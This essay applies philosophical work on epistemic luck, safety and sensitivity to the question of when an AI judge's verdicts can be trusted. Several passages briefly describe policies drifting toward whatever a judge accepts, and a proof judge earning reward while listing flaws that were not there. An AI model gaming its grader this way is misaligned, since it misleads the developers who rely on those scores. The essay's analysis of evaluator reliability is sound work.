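# Epistemic luck and when to trust an AI evaluator

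## What does it mean for an AI judge to be right by luck?

An AI judge is an AI model that grades the output of another model. Some judges are language models that return a verdict in words, such as "correct", "harmful" or "A is better than B". Others are reward models, which return only a score. Developers rely on judges because people cannot read everything that AI systems produce. But a judge's verdict can be correct by accident. In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, epistemic luck is the kind of luck that makes a belief true but seems to keep it from being knowledge. Someone who believes a judge's verdict may therefore have a true belief without knowing that it is true.

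### How an AI judge works

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a judge of mathematical proofs that Shao, Luo and colleagues built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. The judge takes a problem, a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and a grading guide, and returns a list of flaws and a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or gap. To train it, the team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. For each of these proofs, the judge received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ the judge's, so the reward was 1 when the scores matched and 0 when they differed by a full point.

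Researchers also usually test a finished judge against human labels, counting how often the two match. Agreement with people is a central requirement in this field, according to *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026). For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, a judge compared each answer with a reference answer and returned yes or no. It matched the human label on 92.67% of 300 answers. When people disagree among themselves, a judge can't agree with all of them, so researchers check whether it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), these rates were 86.7% and 88.9%, respectively.

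A single percentage doesn't show whether a judge errs mostly by accepting bad outputs or by rejecting good ones. Researchers therefore often separate the true positive rate, the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, from the false positive rate, the share of bad outputs that it accepts. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 888 proofs that mathematicians had labelled. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 96% of the valid proofs but also about 62% of the invalid ones, so its acceptance of a proof was weak evidence that the proof was valid.

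How much any of this matters depends on what people do with the verdicts. The DeepSeek team used theirs in three ways:

- **To settle a single case.** On the hardest contest problems, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs and rewrote the best of them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one proof passed all 64 of its checks.
- **To estimate an average.** Several models each wrote eight proofs for each of 91 problems, and the judge's verdicts gave every model a mean score.
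- **To reward a policy.** The policy is the model whose outputs the judge grades. It wrote proofs, the judge scored them, and training made high-scoring kinds of proof more likely.

Wrong verdicts can cancel out in an average. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 proofs, of which 600 are valid, and it rejects 40 valid proofs and accepts 40 invalid ones. The pass rate is still correct at 60%, although 80 verdicts are wrong. A correct pass rate doesn't help a mathematician who needs to know whether one particular proof is valid. In training, the policy can still drift towards whatever the judge accepts, including invalid proofs.

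### Justified true belief and the stopped clock

Someone who correctly guesses the top card of a shuffled deck did not know the card, because knowledge requires more than being right. On the traditional account, a person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) convinced most philosophers that this account fails.

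Gettier's argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that people can be justified in believing something false, as when good evidence misleads them. The second is that if someone is justified in believing one thing and deduces another from it, they are justified in believing the second thing too. Gettier then describes two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and he believes it on strong evidence, but he does not know it, because his evidence is about the coins in Jones's pocket and the belief is true because of the coins in his own.

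Philosophers call a case like this a Gettier case. The belief is true and justified but is not knowledge, because its truth is unconnected with its justification. Such cases are much older than the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* quotes one from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, in which travellers mistake a mirage for water but find real water under a rock when they reach the spot. In *My Philosophical Development*, Bertrand Russell imagines looking at a stopped clock that he believes is going, at a moment when it happens to show the right time. His belief about the time is true, but he does not know the time. Griffin (2015) traces the clock to Russell's earlier book *Human Knowledge* and credits him with largely anticipating Gettier.

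The clock is a better model for an AI judge than the ten coins are, because people consult a clock instead of working out the time for themselves. It also shows how a test can mislead. A clock that stopped at two o'clock will pass every inspection if the inspector always checks it at two in the afternoon.

An AI judge can be right by luck in the same way as the clock. Suppose a company tests a judge on 1,000 solutions to algebra problems. Nearly all the correct solutions came from a strong model that sets out its work in numbered steps, and nearly all the wrong ones came from a weak model that writes loose paragraphs. A judge that responds only to numbered steps will match the human labels almost perfectly. An engineer who has seen that result sends the judge a new solution in numbered steps, gets the verdict "correct", and believes it. The solution is correct, so her belief is true, and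 the test record gives her a reason for it much like the one people have for believing a clock. But the judge responded only to the layout, so it would have given the same verdict if step four had contained a sign error.

One could object that such a lopsided test never justified her belief. That may be right, but then she still lacks knowledge, for a simpler reason than Gettier's.

The parallel between AI judges and Gettier's and Russell's cases is an inference, since neither was writing about AI, but recent work comes close to it. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that when a person relies on an algorithm that depends on the wrong features, luck is built into the process that forms the person's belief. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea of epistemic luck to language models that act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly.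 The DeepSeek team saw the danger in their own training method, where a judge could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while listing flaws the proof did not contain. When they added a second model to grade the judge's stated reasons, the reasons improved markedly, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

### Whose knowledge is at issue?

In the algebra example, the engineer is the one who knows or fails to know, and the judge is a source, like the clock. We can ask whether a person can learn the time from a clock without deciding whether clocks have beliefs. For the same reason, we can leave open whether a language model believes its own verdicts. This fits a proposal by the philosopher Edward Craig, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as the view that people have a concept of knowledge in order to flag reliable informants, so that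 others can tell whom to trust.

Whether the judge's luck matters depends on what the person relies on. An engineer who reads "incorrect" and checks nothing further has only the judge's verdict to rely on. If she works through the step the judge flagged and sees that it fails, she has her own reason to accept the verdict, and it no longer matters whether the judge found the flaw by luck.

During training, often nobody reads the individual verdicts, so nobody forms a belief based on any one of them. But the developer may take rising scores to mean that the policy's proofs are getting better, and that belief can also be true by luck.

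### Close worlds and changing inputs

"By accident" and "by luck" are vague, and epistemologists have tried to make them precise. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, explains luck using close worlds, which are ways things could easily have gone, given how they actually are. On his account, an event is lucky if it actually happens but does not happen in a wide class of close worlds where the relevant starting conditions are the same.

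An improbable outcome can still be close, in the sense that little about the world would have to change for it to happen. Pritchard compares a ticket in a national lottery with a bet, at similar odds, that he will win the 100 metres at the next Olympics. A losing ticket would have won if a few coloured balls had fallen differently, but a great deal would have to change for Pritchard to win the race. Luck also comes in degrees. Someone a sniper's bullet misses by inches is luckier than someone it misses by a yard, because less would have to change for the bullet to hit.

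By the same idea, a true belief is lucky when the same way of forming it leads to false beliefs in many close worlds. The engineer's belief looks lucky on this test, because models that write in numbered steps still make sign errors, and one such error would have given her a false belief on the same grounds. Epistemologists have defined two exact conditions along these lines, called safety and sensitivity. Roughly, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, and sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false.

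Reliabilism instead holds that a belief is justified if the process that formed it mostly yields true beliefs. This view suits people who test AI judges, since a high score on a fair sample is evidence that a judge's process is reliable. But a high score sometimes requires little skill. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* gives the example of a disease that 2% of patients have. A model that rarely reports the disease will be right nearly all the time, even if its outputs have almost no connection with who is ill. Similarly, a judge that accepts everything is right 98% of the time when 98% of the outputs are good.

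A track record also reflects how well a process works in particular conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes two thinkers who reason in exactly the same way. One lives in the ordinary world and the other in a world where a demon arranges constant deceptions, so their habits of thought are reliable only for the first. AI judges face a much milder version of this problem, called distribution shift, when people use them on inputs that differ from those they were tested on. The DeepSeek team caused such a shift by improving their proof-writing model. It began to write new kinds of proof whose flaws the judge could miss on a single reading, so the team had to keep retraining the judge.

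Close worlds concern what could easily have happened with this one verdict, while distribution shift concerns the inputs that actually turn up. The two often occur together. If solutions that fool the judge arrive every day, the engineer could easily have opened one of them.

### Luck that matters and luck that does not

Luck is often compatible with knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Mylan Engel, in which a bank robber's mask slips and the teller sees that the robber is the bank's president. The teller was lucky to get that evidence but, given the evidence, is not right by accident, and so knows who the robber is. Engel calls this evidential luck and contrasts it with veritic luck, where it is an accident that the belief is true given the evidence. Similarly, an engineer might pick one file out of thousands on a whim, run a competent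 AI judge on it, and learn of a real error that everyone had missed. She was lucky to pick that file, but that is no reason to doubt the judge's verdict.

Veritic luck comes in two forms. Pritchard calls one of them intervening luck, in which something stops a method from reaching the truth but a coincidence makes the result correct anyway. In his example, a farmer sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a hairy dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight behind it. In the example from *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010), a freak gust blows an archer's well-aimed arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The engineer has this kind of luck with the judge that responds to numbered steps. The judge's verdict doesn't depend on the algebra, but the solution happens to be correct.

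With environmental luck, nothing interferes, but the surroundings make error likely. The standard example is Henry, who drives through a county full of barn façades, happens to look at the only real barn, and believes that it is a barn. His eyes work, and he is looking at the thing his belief is about, but he would have been wrong at almost any other spot along the road. In the archer version, the archer shoots well and hits his target, unaware that a forcefield protects every other target he might have chosen.

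Suppose a judge checks algebra competently but cannot detect a misquoted theorem, and nearly every solution in the queue misquotes one. The engineer happens to open the one that doesn't. The algebra is right, so the judge returns "correct", and the verdict is true. Had she opened the next solution, she would have got the same verdict and believed something false.

Philosophers disagree about whether environmental luck rules out knowledge. Pritchard thinks it does, but grants that the intuition is weaker than in the farmer's case because the believer deserves more credit for being right. Ernest Sosa, who explains knowledge as a success that manifests the believer's skill, accepts that Henry knows he is looking at a barn.

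This dispute matters less than one might expect to someone deciding whether to rely on a judge, because the engineer will go on to open more files. Pritchard discusses a case by the philosopher Christoph Kelp that illustrates this. A demon wants Chris to believe it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs, and is ready to tamper with the clock if necessary. Chris happens to come down at exactly 8:22, so the demon leaves the clock alone. The clock is accurate and working, but Pritchard still calls it, for practical purposes, a stopped clock. The same is true of the algebra judge in that queue, whatever one decides about the single file.

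The difference between the two kinds of luck matters when trying to find the fault. Examining closely how the numbered-steps judge reached its verdict could expose the problem, even on a correct solution. Examining the algebra judge in the same way would show careful, relevant work on the file in front of it, so finding its fault requires looking at the rest of the queue.

### Trusting a verdict

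Trusting a verdict here means treating it as settling the matter without a further check. A team that releases whatever its judge passes is trusting the judge, even if the team has private doubts. A mathematician who takes a verdict as a hint about where to look, and then reads the proof, is not trusting it in this sense. Trust also depends on how the verdict is used. Someone can reasonably accept a judge's average over 1,000 proofs and still call in an expert before announcing that one of those proofs solves an open problem.

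The DeepSeek team checked the verdicts of its automatic evaluation in one setting and trusted them in another. When it reported results on mathematics competitions, it had mathematicians assess the highest-scoring proofs, including proofs that had already passed all 64 automatic checks. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced human labels for new proofs entirely with automatic ones. The team trusted these labels because they had agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

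## What separates knowledge from a lucky true belief?

Robert Nozick proposed the sensitivity condition in 1981. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard later developed versions of the safety condition, which has largely replaced it. Both conditions compare the actual world with other ways things could have gone, but they use different alternatives, so they sometimes give different results about whether a person knows something.

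### Sensitivity

On Nozick's condition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* states it, S knows that P by a method M only if, were P false, S would not believe P by M. In symbols, leaving out the method:

¬P □→ ¬B(P)

Here ¬ means "not", B(P) means "S believes P", and X □→ Y means "if X were true, Y would be true". The condition is met if S does not believe P in the closest world where P is false. Suppose someone sees a tree in her garden and believes it is there. In the closest world without the tree, nobody planted one, so she sees a bare lawn and doesn't believe there is a tree. Her belief therefore meets the condition. She would wrongly believe in the tree if she were a brain in a vat and a machine fed her the image of one, but worlds like that differ too much from the actual one to be the closest. Nozick could therefore say that she knows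 about the tree even though she could not detect such a deception, and this answer to scepticism won his account many supporters.

Nozick's grandmother case, which Piller (2019) recounts in *Beware of Safety*, shows why the reference to a method is needed. A grandmother sees her grandchild and can tell that the child is well. Had the child been ill, the family would have kept the two apart and told her that all was well, so she would still have believed the child was well, but on the family's word. She actually found out by looking, and if the child had been ill, looking would not have led her to that belief.

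### Three versions of safety

Sosa's version, from 1999, turns Nozick's conditional around. Instead of asking what S would believe if P were false, it asks whether P would be true if S believed it:

B(P) □→ P

The standard reading of such conditionals considers only the closest world in which S believes P. If S already believes P, that is the actual world, so every true belief would meet the condition. Sosa therefore requires P to be true in all the close worlds in which S believes it on the same basis. Close worlds in which S has no belief about P don't violate this requirement. A pedestrian who sees a car coming could easily have been watching a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car, but that is no reason to doubt what she saw.

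On Williamson's version of safety, someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case, either in that belief or in a similar one held on similar grounds. Suppose someone glances at a tree, judges it to be exactly 480 inches tall, and is right. She would have made the same judgment about a tree of 481 inches, so she does not know the height to the inch. On Williamson's account, which cases count as similar depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows, so he does not offer safety as a test that one could apply without already having a view about knowledge.

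On Pritchard's account, luck comes in degrees, so a false belief in a very close possible world counts heavily against knowledge, and one in a more distant world counts less. *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) allows no error in the very closest worlds and progressively more in worlds further away.

| Version | Which beliefs must be true | Error tolerated in close worlds |
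|---|---|---|
| Sosa (1999) | The same belief, held on the same basis | None |
| Williamson | Similar beliefs, held on similar bases | None |
| Pritchard | Any belief formed on the same basis | None in the very closest worlds, some further out |

The last column matters for any judge that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose a translation judge is good but misses one rare idiom, and an engineer uses it to check a document that doesn't contain the idiom. If the idiom could have appeared there only after a string of editorial changes, Pritchard can still count her belief as safe. Sosa and Williamson can count it as safe only if they deny that a world with those changes is close at all.

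### Why the two conditions are not equivalent

If sensitivity and safety were plain "if" statements, they would be the same condition, because "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A". But they are statements about what would have happened, and for those the equivalence can fail. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example of Boris and Olga. If Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, because he would gladly have gone without her.

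A belief can be sensitive without being safe. In a case from Alvin Goldman, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to show the correct figure, 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. But in another close world, nothing distracts her and she believes a wrong reading, so her belief is not safe.

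An AI judge could also produce a belief that is sensitive but unsafe. Suppose a program works, and the smallest change that would have broken it is a missing bracket, which the judge would have caught. The judge would have missed a slightly larger change, an error in how many times a loop runs. An engineer who believes the judge's "correct" verdict has a sensitive belief, because she would not have held it in the closest world in which the program fails. Her belief is still unsafe, because the loop error could easily have occurred, and she would then have wrongly believed that the program worked.

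A verdict can also be safe without being sensitive. Suppose a policy almost never gets a two-digit sum wrong, and the judge that grades its sums accepts every answer. The verdict "correct" is safe because it could not easily have been false, but it is not sensitive because the judge would have accepted a wrong sum too. All the safety comes from the policy, and a better judge would add nothing to it.

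### The stopped clock and the fake barns

The belief in Russell's stopped clock case fails both conditions. Someone looks at the clock at noon, when it happens to show noon. Had it not been noon, the hands would have been in the same place and she would have believed the same thing, so her belief is insensitive. It is also unsafe, because she could easily have looked a minute earlier and been wrong, though this result requires counting worlds in which she forms the belief a little earlier or later as close.

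The fake-barn case, which Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet, seems to follow the same pattern. Henry looks at the one real barn in a county full of façades and believes it is a barn. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, argues that if the object had not been a barn, it would have been a façade, and Henry would still have taken it for a barn. His belief is therefore insensitive. It is also unsafe, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. In an ordinary county, if there were no barn on that spot, there would be an empty field, and the same glance gives him knowledge.

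If Henry's belief is about that particular building, it could not have been false, since a barn is arguably a barn in every world in which it exists. The belief therefore meets Sosa's 1999 condition. Williamson and Pritchard can still deny that Henry knows, because he could easily have pointed at a façade and formed a different, false belief in the same way.

Sosa later stopped treating safety as part of knowledge, and he accepts that Henry knows. *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* (Kelp, 2011) explains that Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge. "Animal" knowledge is a belief that is correct because of the believer's skill. "Reflective" knowledge also requires a second skilful and correct belief, that the first belief was correct because of skill. Henry has only animal knowledge, and Sosa thinks this is why people hesitate to say that he knows.

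Kelp finds this too generous and notes that cases like Henry's need not be exotic. Gina, a diamond expert, picks a stone at random from a handful. All but one are fakes that only a laboratory could detect, and she happens to pick the one real diamond, which is there by accident. She does her usual check and concludes that it is real. If she knows this, she would seem entitled to tell a buyer so, but Kelp thinks it would be very unwise to grant her that authority. The same concern applies to an engineer who relies on a judge's verdict to assure customers that a program has no security holes, when the judge would have missed the holes in nearly every other program it was given that week.

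Other philosophers argue that safety is too strict. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone who drinks a glass of pure water and believes that it is pure. The person beside her has just won the lottery, but very nearly lost, and would then have spiked the water with a toxin that has no taste, smell or colour. Neta and Rohrbaugh think the drinker knows that the water is pure, although she could easily have been wrong. Pritchard denies this and suggests that people confuse her case with that of someone who happens to overhear a conversation. The eavesdropper has only evidential luck, like the teller who recognised the bank robber, whereas the drinker could easily have believed the same thing about poisoned water. Guindon, in *Luck and normative achievements*, also rejects the safety requirement, arguing from an analogy with other achievements that exclude luck.

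The water case is hard to judge. Suppose a team nearly installed a faulty update to its AI judge last night but cancelled it, and this morning the judge works as it always has. It seems harsh to say that nobody can learn anything from the judge today because of what almost happened. The difference from Henry's case that matters to a user is that the danger has passed, whereas Henry will meet another façade at the next bend.

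### What sensitivity rules out

Most of the case against sensitivity depends on closure under known entailment, the principle that if S knows that P, and knows that P entails Q, then S knows that Q. The principle seems to be little more than the idea that people can extend their knowledge by deduction.

Sensitivity conflicts with closure, the principle that a person who knows something also knows what she can see follows from it. A person might reason that she has hands, and therefore is not a handless brain in a vat. Her belief that she has hands is sensitive, because if she lost them she would notice. Her belief that she is not a handless brain in a vat is insensitive, because a brain in a vat would believe the same. On this account, she knows that she has hands but doesn't know something that obviously follows from it. Nozick accepted this result and gave up closure as a general principle.

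The problem arises even without skeptical scenarios such as brains in vats. Suppose an engineer learns from a good judge that the translation in a file is accurate. If the translation had been inaccurate, the judge would have rejected it and she would not have believed it was accurate, so her belief is sensitive. She then infers that the judge did not accept the file by mistake. That belief is insensitive, because if the judge had accepted a bad translation, she would have trusted the judge and drawn the same inference. On Nozick's condition, she can know that the translation is accurate without knowing that the judge did not accept it by mistake.

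Safety avoids this. If the translation is accurate in every close world where she believes it is, then in those worlds she is also right to infer that the judge made no mistake about it. The safety theorist doesn't say that she has checked the judge merely by believing it, though some readers may think the view makes checking that easy. If the judge could easily have been wrong, neither her belief about the translation nor her belief about the judge was safe.

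Requiring sensitivity also seems to rule out much of what people know by induction. In an example of Sosa's that Pritchard develops, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his building and believes a few moments later that it is in the basement. The chute is well maintained and has never failed, so surely he knows where the bag is. Yet he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged, so his belief is insensitive. It is still safe, because a lot would have had to go wrong for the bag to snag. If the bag only just cleared a rough edge in the chute each time, his belief would be unsafe, and he would no longer seem to know.

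People often rely on software the way Ernie does. An engineer who has watched a well-maintained judge process a nightly batch for two years believes at breakfast that last night's batch is finished. She hasn't checked, and she would believe the same thing if the job had crashed. A condition on knowledge that rules out this belief would also rule out much of what else she knows.

### How close is close?

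Many of the difficulties with safety come from the word "easily". Suppose Henry is on foot and the nearest façade is too far away for him to have reached. People tend to say he could easily have been wrong only if they think he doesn't know. Williamson accepts that in some cases like this we can't judge how close the possibility of error is independently of judging whether someone knows. That may be fine for a philosopher who wants to describe the structure of knowledge, but it is less helpful to someone who hoped to use safety to find out whether she knows.

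It is just as unclear what counts as the same method. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Williamson divides methods very finely. He counts looking at a wedding ring to learn that someone is married as one method if that person always wears the ring when married, and as another if they don't. An engineer's method could be "asking the judge", "asking the judge about algebra" or "asking the judge about algebra from this particular policy". If her method is just "asking the judge", a judge that is very bad at geometry gives her unsafe beliefs about algebra, but with a narrow enough description, almost any correct verdict counts as safe.

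Lotteries are a harder test. Lottie holds a ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. After the draw, without hearing the result, she correctly concludes from the odds that she has lost. Luttie has also lost, and believes it because she has read the result in a reliable newspaper. Most people say that Luttie knows she has lost and Lottie doesn't, even though a misprint in the paper is more likely than a win.

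Sensitivity explains this. If Luttie had won, she would have read so in the newspaper, but if Lottie had won, the odds would have looked the same to her. Safety can explain it too, because Lottie could easily have won, even though a win was improbable. Luttie would have been wrong only if someone at the newspaper had mistyped the number and several careful editors had missed it.

John Greco saw a dilemma in these two cases. If safety requires truth only in most close worlds, Lottie's belief is safe, because her ticket loses in nearly all of them. If it requires truth in every close world, Ernie's belief may be unsafe, because a bag probably gets stuck in some fairly close world. Pritchard avoids the dilemma with his sliding scale. He tolerates no error in very close worlds, where Lottie's lies, but tolerates some in more distant worlds, where Ernie's lies.

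Lotteries also cause trouble for closure, which safety was supposed to protect. Suzy apparently knows that she won't afford a house this year. If she can't afford one, her lottery ticket will lose. By closure, she should be able to know that her ticket will lose, but most people deny that she can know this before the result is out.

In *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, Ochoa (2025) argues that no reasonable version of safety covers every lottery. In the Intergalactic Lottery, each of an astronomical number of planets chooses one digit of the winning number, by a process that takes nearly five thousand years. On one planet, fungus grows over platforms of 16,000 square kilometres until a patch looks like a digit. Annie correctly concludes from the odds that her ticket has lost. A different winning number would have required enormous changes across the galaxy, so the number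 is the same in every close world and her belief is safe. But she seems no better placed than Lottie to know that her ticket has lost. Ochoa concludes that either a safe belief can be true by luck, or luck is not the problem with beliefs about lotteries.

Even if intuitions about fungus on a galactic scale deserve little weight, Annie and Lottie reason in the same way from the same sort of evidence. It would be odd if the size of the mechanism that picked the winner made the difference between them.

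### When the verdict could not have been false

Judges of mathematics raise a separate problem, because a true theorem is true in every possible world. Suppose a judge reads a theorem with its proof and returns "correct", and a mathematician believes the theorem on that basis. If the theorem is true, there is no close world in which she believes it and is wrong, so her belief satisfies Sosa's 1999 condition even if the judge decided by tossing a coin. Sensitivity does not help either, because it depends on what she would believe in the closest world where the theorem is false, and there is no such world. Nozick accepted that his sensitivity condition could not explain knowledge of necessary truths.

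Rewording the belief as "The file contains a valid proof" helps only a little. That belief could have been false, since the file could have contained a different proof. But the mathematician also wants to know whether the theorem is true, and it seems luck can prevent that knowledge too.

Pritchard responds with the example of Mathema, who uses a calculator to work out 12 × 13. The calculator is broken and produces random numbers, but this time it shows the correct answer, 156. Mathema's belief that 12 × 13 = 156 could not have been false, but he could easily have seen 157 and believed that instead. Pritchard therefore considers any belief the person would have formed in the same way, even if it differs from the one they actually formed.

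This repair also applies to the judge. Suppose the theorem says that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, and the proof is by induction. It shows that the formula holds for 1, and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The judge accepts any proof that has a paragraph labelled "base case" followed by one labelled "inductive step". The policy could easily have written n(n − 1)/2 by mistake, with a proof laid out in the same way, and the judge would have accepted that too. The mathematician would then have believed a false formula on the same basis. So her actual belief is unsafe, although what she believes could not have been false. A judge that worked through the base case would have caught the mistake, because the wrong formula gives 0 instead of 1 for n = 1.

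It is hard to say which other beliefs count. If every mistake the judge could easily make counts, then a possible error about topology prevents its correct verdict on a simple sum from being knowledge. If only verdicts on nearly identical proofs count, the condition may fail to rule out the luck it was meant to exclude. Pritchard counts beliefs with the same basis, and Williamson counts similar beliefs with similar bases, but Zhao points out in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* that both answers depend on how one individuates a basis.

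Zhao illustrates this with a case from Sven Bernecker. Mia walks into a football bar and asks a customer how the match ended. He tells her, correctly, that it was a draw. The regulars are reliable about who won but often wrong about the exact score, and he could easily have given her a false score. Surely she knows that it was a draw. A safety theorist can agree by defining the basis of her belief narrowly, as being told by a customer that the match was a draw. The same question arises for the DeepSeek judge, which early in its training could give a proof the right score while listing flaws that weren't there. Whether those errors make a belief in the score unsafe depends on whether the score and the list of flaws share a basis.

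Zhao's main objection is that no way of drawing this line gives the right answer in two further cases. In one, Roger has a friend, Novak, who works for the British intelligence service MI6 and is reliable on every question but one. Novak wrongly believes that MI6 keeps a secret collection of brains in vats, and to hide this from Roger, he says there is no such collection. Roger believes him and is right, but only because Novak lied about something he was himself wrong about. Zhao takes this to be plain luck. Yet Roger could not easily have been wrong about the brains, since the technology doesn't exist, and Novak would have told him the truth on every other topic, so his belief counts as safe even on the repaired condition.

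A safety theorist could classify Roger's belief as unsafe by also counting a false belief he might easily have formed on Novak's word, that Novak himself thinks there are no such brains. But this causes a problem in the case of Stella, a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds. She prepares her lesson from good sources and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they seem to learn this from her. If they had asked whether she believed it, school rules would have required her to say yes, and they would have formed a false belief about her opinion. Roger's belief and the pupils' are therefore both unsafe if beliefs about the speaker's opinion count, and both safe if they don't, though only Roger's should be unsafe.

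A defender might say that Stella speaks for a curriculum while Novak speaks only for himself. Zhao replies that one can change the stories to remove this difference, for instance by giving Novak an official role too. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, also doubt that Williamson's or Pritchard's answer works. *Pritchard’s Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that Pritchard's repair fails even with the ability condition he later added.

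When the judge that looks only for the labels of an induction proof is right, it is still right by luck, because any sensible rule counts the false formula among the relevant alternatives. Zhao's dilemma is a problem in odder cases, such as a judge with two faults that always cancel out on one family of theorems. Its verdicts on those theorems could not easily be wrong, but we would hesitate to say that anyone learns from them. Nobody has yet given a general rule that classes such verdicts as lucky without also denying knowledge that people plainly have.

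### Temp and the hidden helper

In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard argues that knowledge requires safety, but that safety isn't enough. He gives the case of Temp, who uses a thermometer to form beliefs about the temperature of his room. The thermometer is broken, and its reading drifts at random. But someone hidden in the room controls the heating and makes the temperature match the reading whenever Temp looks. Temp's beliefs are always true, and they are safe because they could not easily have been false. Still, it seems clear that he can't learn the temperature from a broken thermometer.

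According to Pritchard, the problem in Temp's case is the direction of fit between belief and fact. The helper makes the room fit Temp's belief, whereas someone who knows the temperature has a belief that fits the room. No version of the safety condition could rule this case out, because safety only requires belief and fact to match across a range of possible worlds, and here they match perfectly.

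An AI version of the case is contrived but not absurd. Suppose an AI judge decides at random whether a chatbot's answers comply with a company's content rules. The people who write the rules trust the judge, so each evening they rewrite the rules to agree with that day's verdicts and apply the new wording to the same answers. By the end of the day, every verdict is true. A manager who checks the record will find no errors, but she will have learned nothing about the answers from the judge.

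Piller makes a similar point with everyday examples. People look for shoes that fit their feet rather than cutting off their toes to fit the shoes. If I believe that someone in my department owns a Ford, I could make sure that I am right by buying one, but this would be cheating. Piller concludes that epistemologists were wrong to care about safe beliefs. People who inquire want to be safe from error themselves, which means being able to get the right answer whichever answer is right. On this view, a judge is worth consulting because it responds to the difference between good and bad outputs, and it does not matter whether a particular verdict of "correct" would have stayed true in nearby worlds.

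Pritchard keeps safety and adds an ability condition. On his theory, someone knows that P if and only if they have a safe true belief that P and this success is to a significant degree creditable to their own cognitive abilities. He takes an ability to be a reliable tendency to form true beliefs, and this tendency must fit in with the person's other ways of forming beliefs. He says Temp's success is due to the helper and not to Temp.

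The phrase "to a significant degree" is meant to cover cases like Jenny's. She gets off a train in an unfamiliar city, asks the first person she meets for directions, and gets good ones. Most philosophers say that she now knows the way. She would not know it if knowledge had to be mainly to the knower's own credit, because most of the credit belongs to her informant. But she deserves some credit, because she would not have asked someone obviously drunk or believed directions that made no sense. People who rely on AI judges are usually in Jenny's position. An engineer can choose a judge sensibly and notice when a verdict looks bizarre, but whether the verdict is correct depends mostly on the judge.

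But if a contribution as small as Jenny's is enough, Temp's seems to be enough too. He reads the dial correctly, has no reason to think anything is wrong, and uses a sensible method, since thermometers are made for finding out the temperature. Kelp has argued that, on Pritchard's own theory, Temp therefore has knowledge. Hudson examines three of Pritchard's arguments against this result, agrees with Kelp, and proposes that Pritchard add a "true description" requirement if he wants to keep denying that Temp knows. In a related criticism, Broncano-Berrocal (2014) argues in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology* that the ability condition does not guarantee the right direction of fit, even though Pritchard added it for that purpose.

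Carter raises another objection in *A Problem for Pritchard’s Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*. Pritchard needs safety and ability to be independent, so that a belief can meet either condition without the other. He uses Temp as an example of safety without ability, and Henry, who spots the real barn by skill but could easily have been wrong, as an example of ability without safety. Carter denies that a success like Henry's is a genuine achievement if the surroundings make it a matter of luck. If Carter is right, a properly stated ability condition might already exclude this kind of luck, making a separate safety condition unnecessary.

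These disputes are about how much credit the believer deserves. The fault in Temp's thermometer is that its reading doesn't depend on the temperature, and we can describe that fault without mentioning credit. The judge of content rules has the same fault. We can ask of any judge whether its verdict depends on the output it evaluates, even if philosophers never agree on how much the person reading the verdict must contribute.

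### Instruments and testimony

Sosa's account of instruments puts the requirement on the device. A reading deserves belief if it belongs to some field of propositions and the instrument, built and placed as it is, would not easily deliver a falsehood in that field. A working kitchen thermometer meets this standard for temperatures within its range. Like Pritchard's repaired version of safety, the standard covers everything the instrument might have shown, not only what it did show, so it also handles mathematics. A calculator that shows 156 deserves belief only if it would not easily have shown a wrong product.

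Sosa's standard may still be too lenient about Temp. If the hidden helper counts as part of the thermometer's circumstances, the thermometer would not easily give a false reading. To rule out Temp's belief as knowledge, we have to leave the helper out of the description of those circumstances or add that the reading must depend on the temperature.

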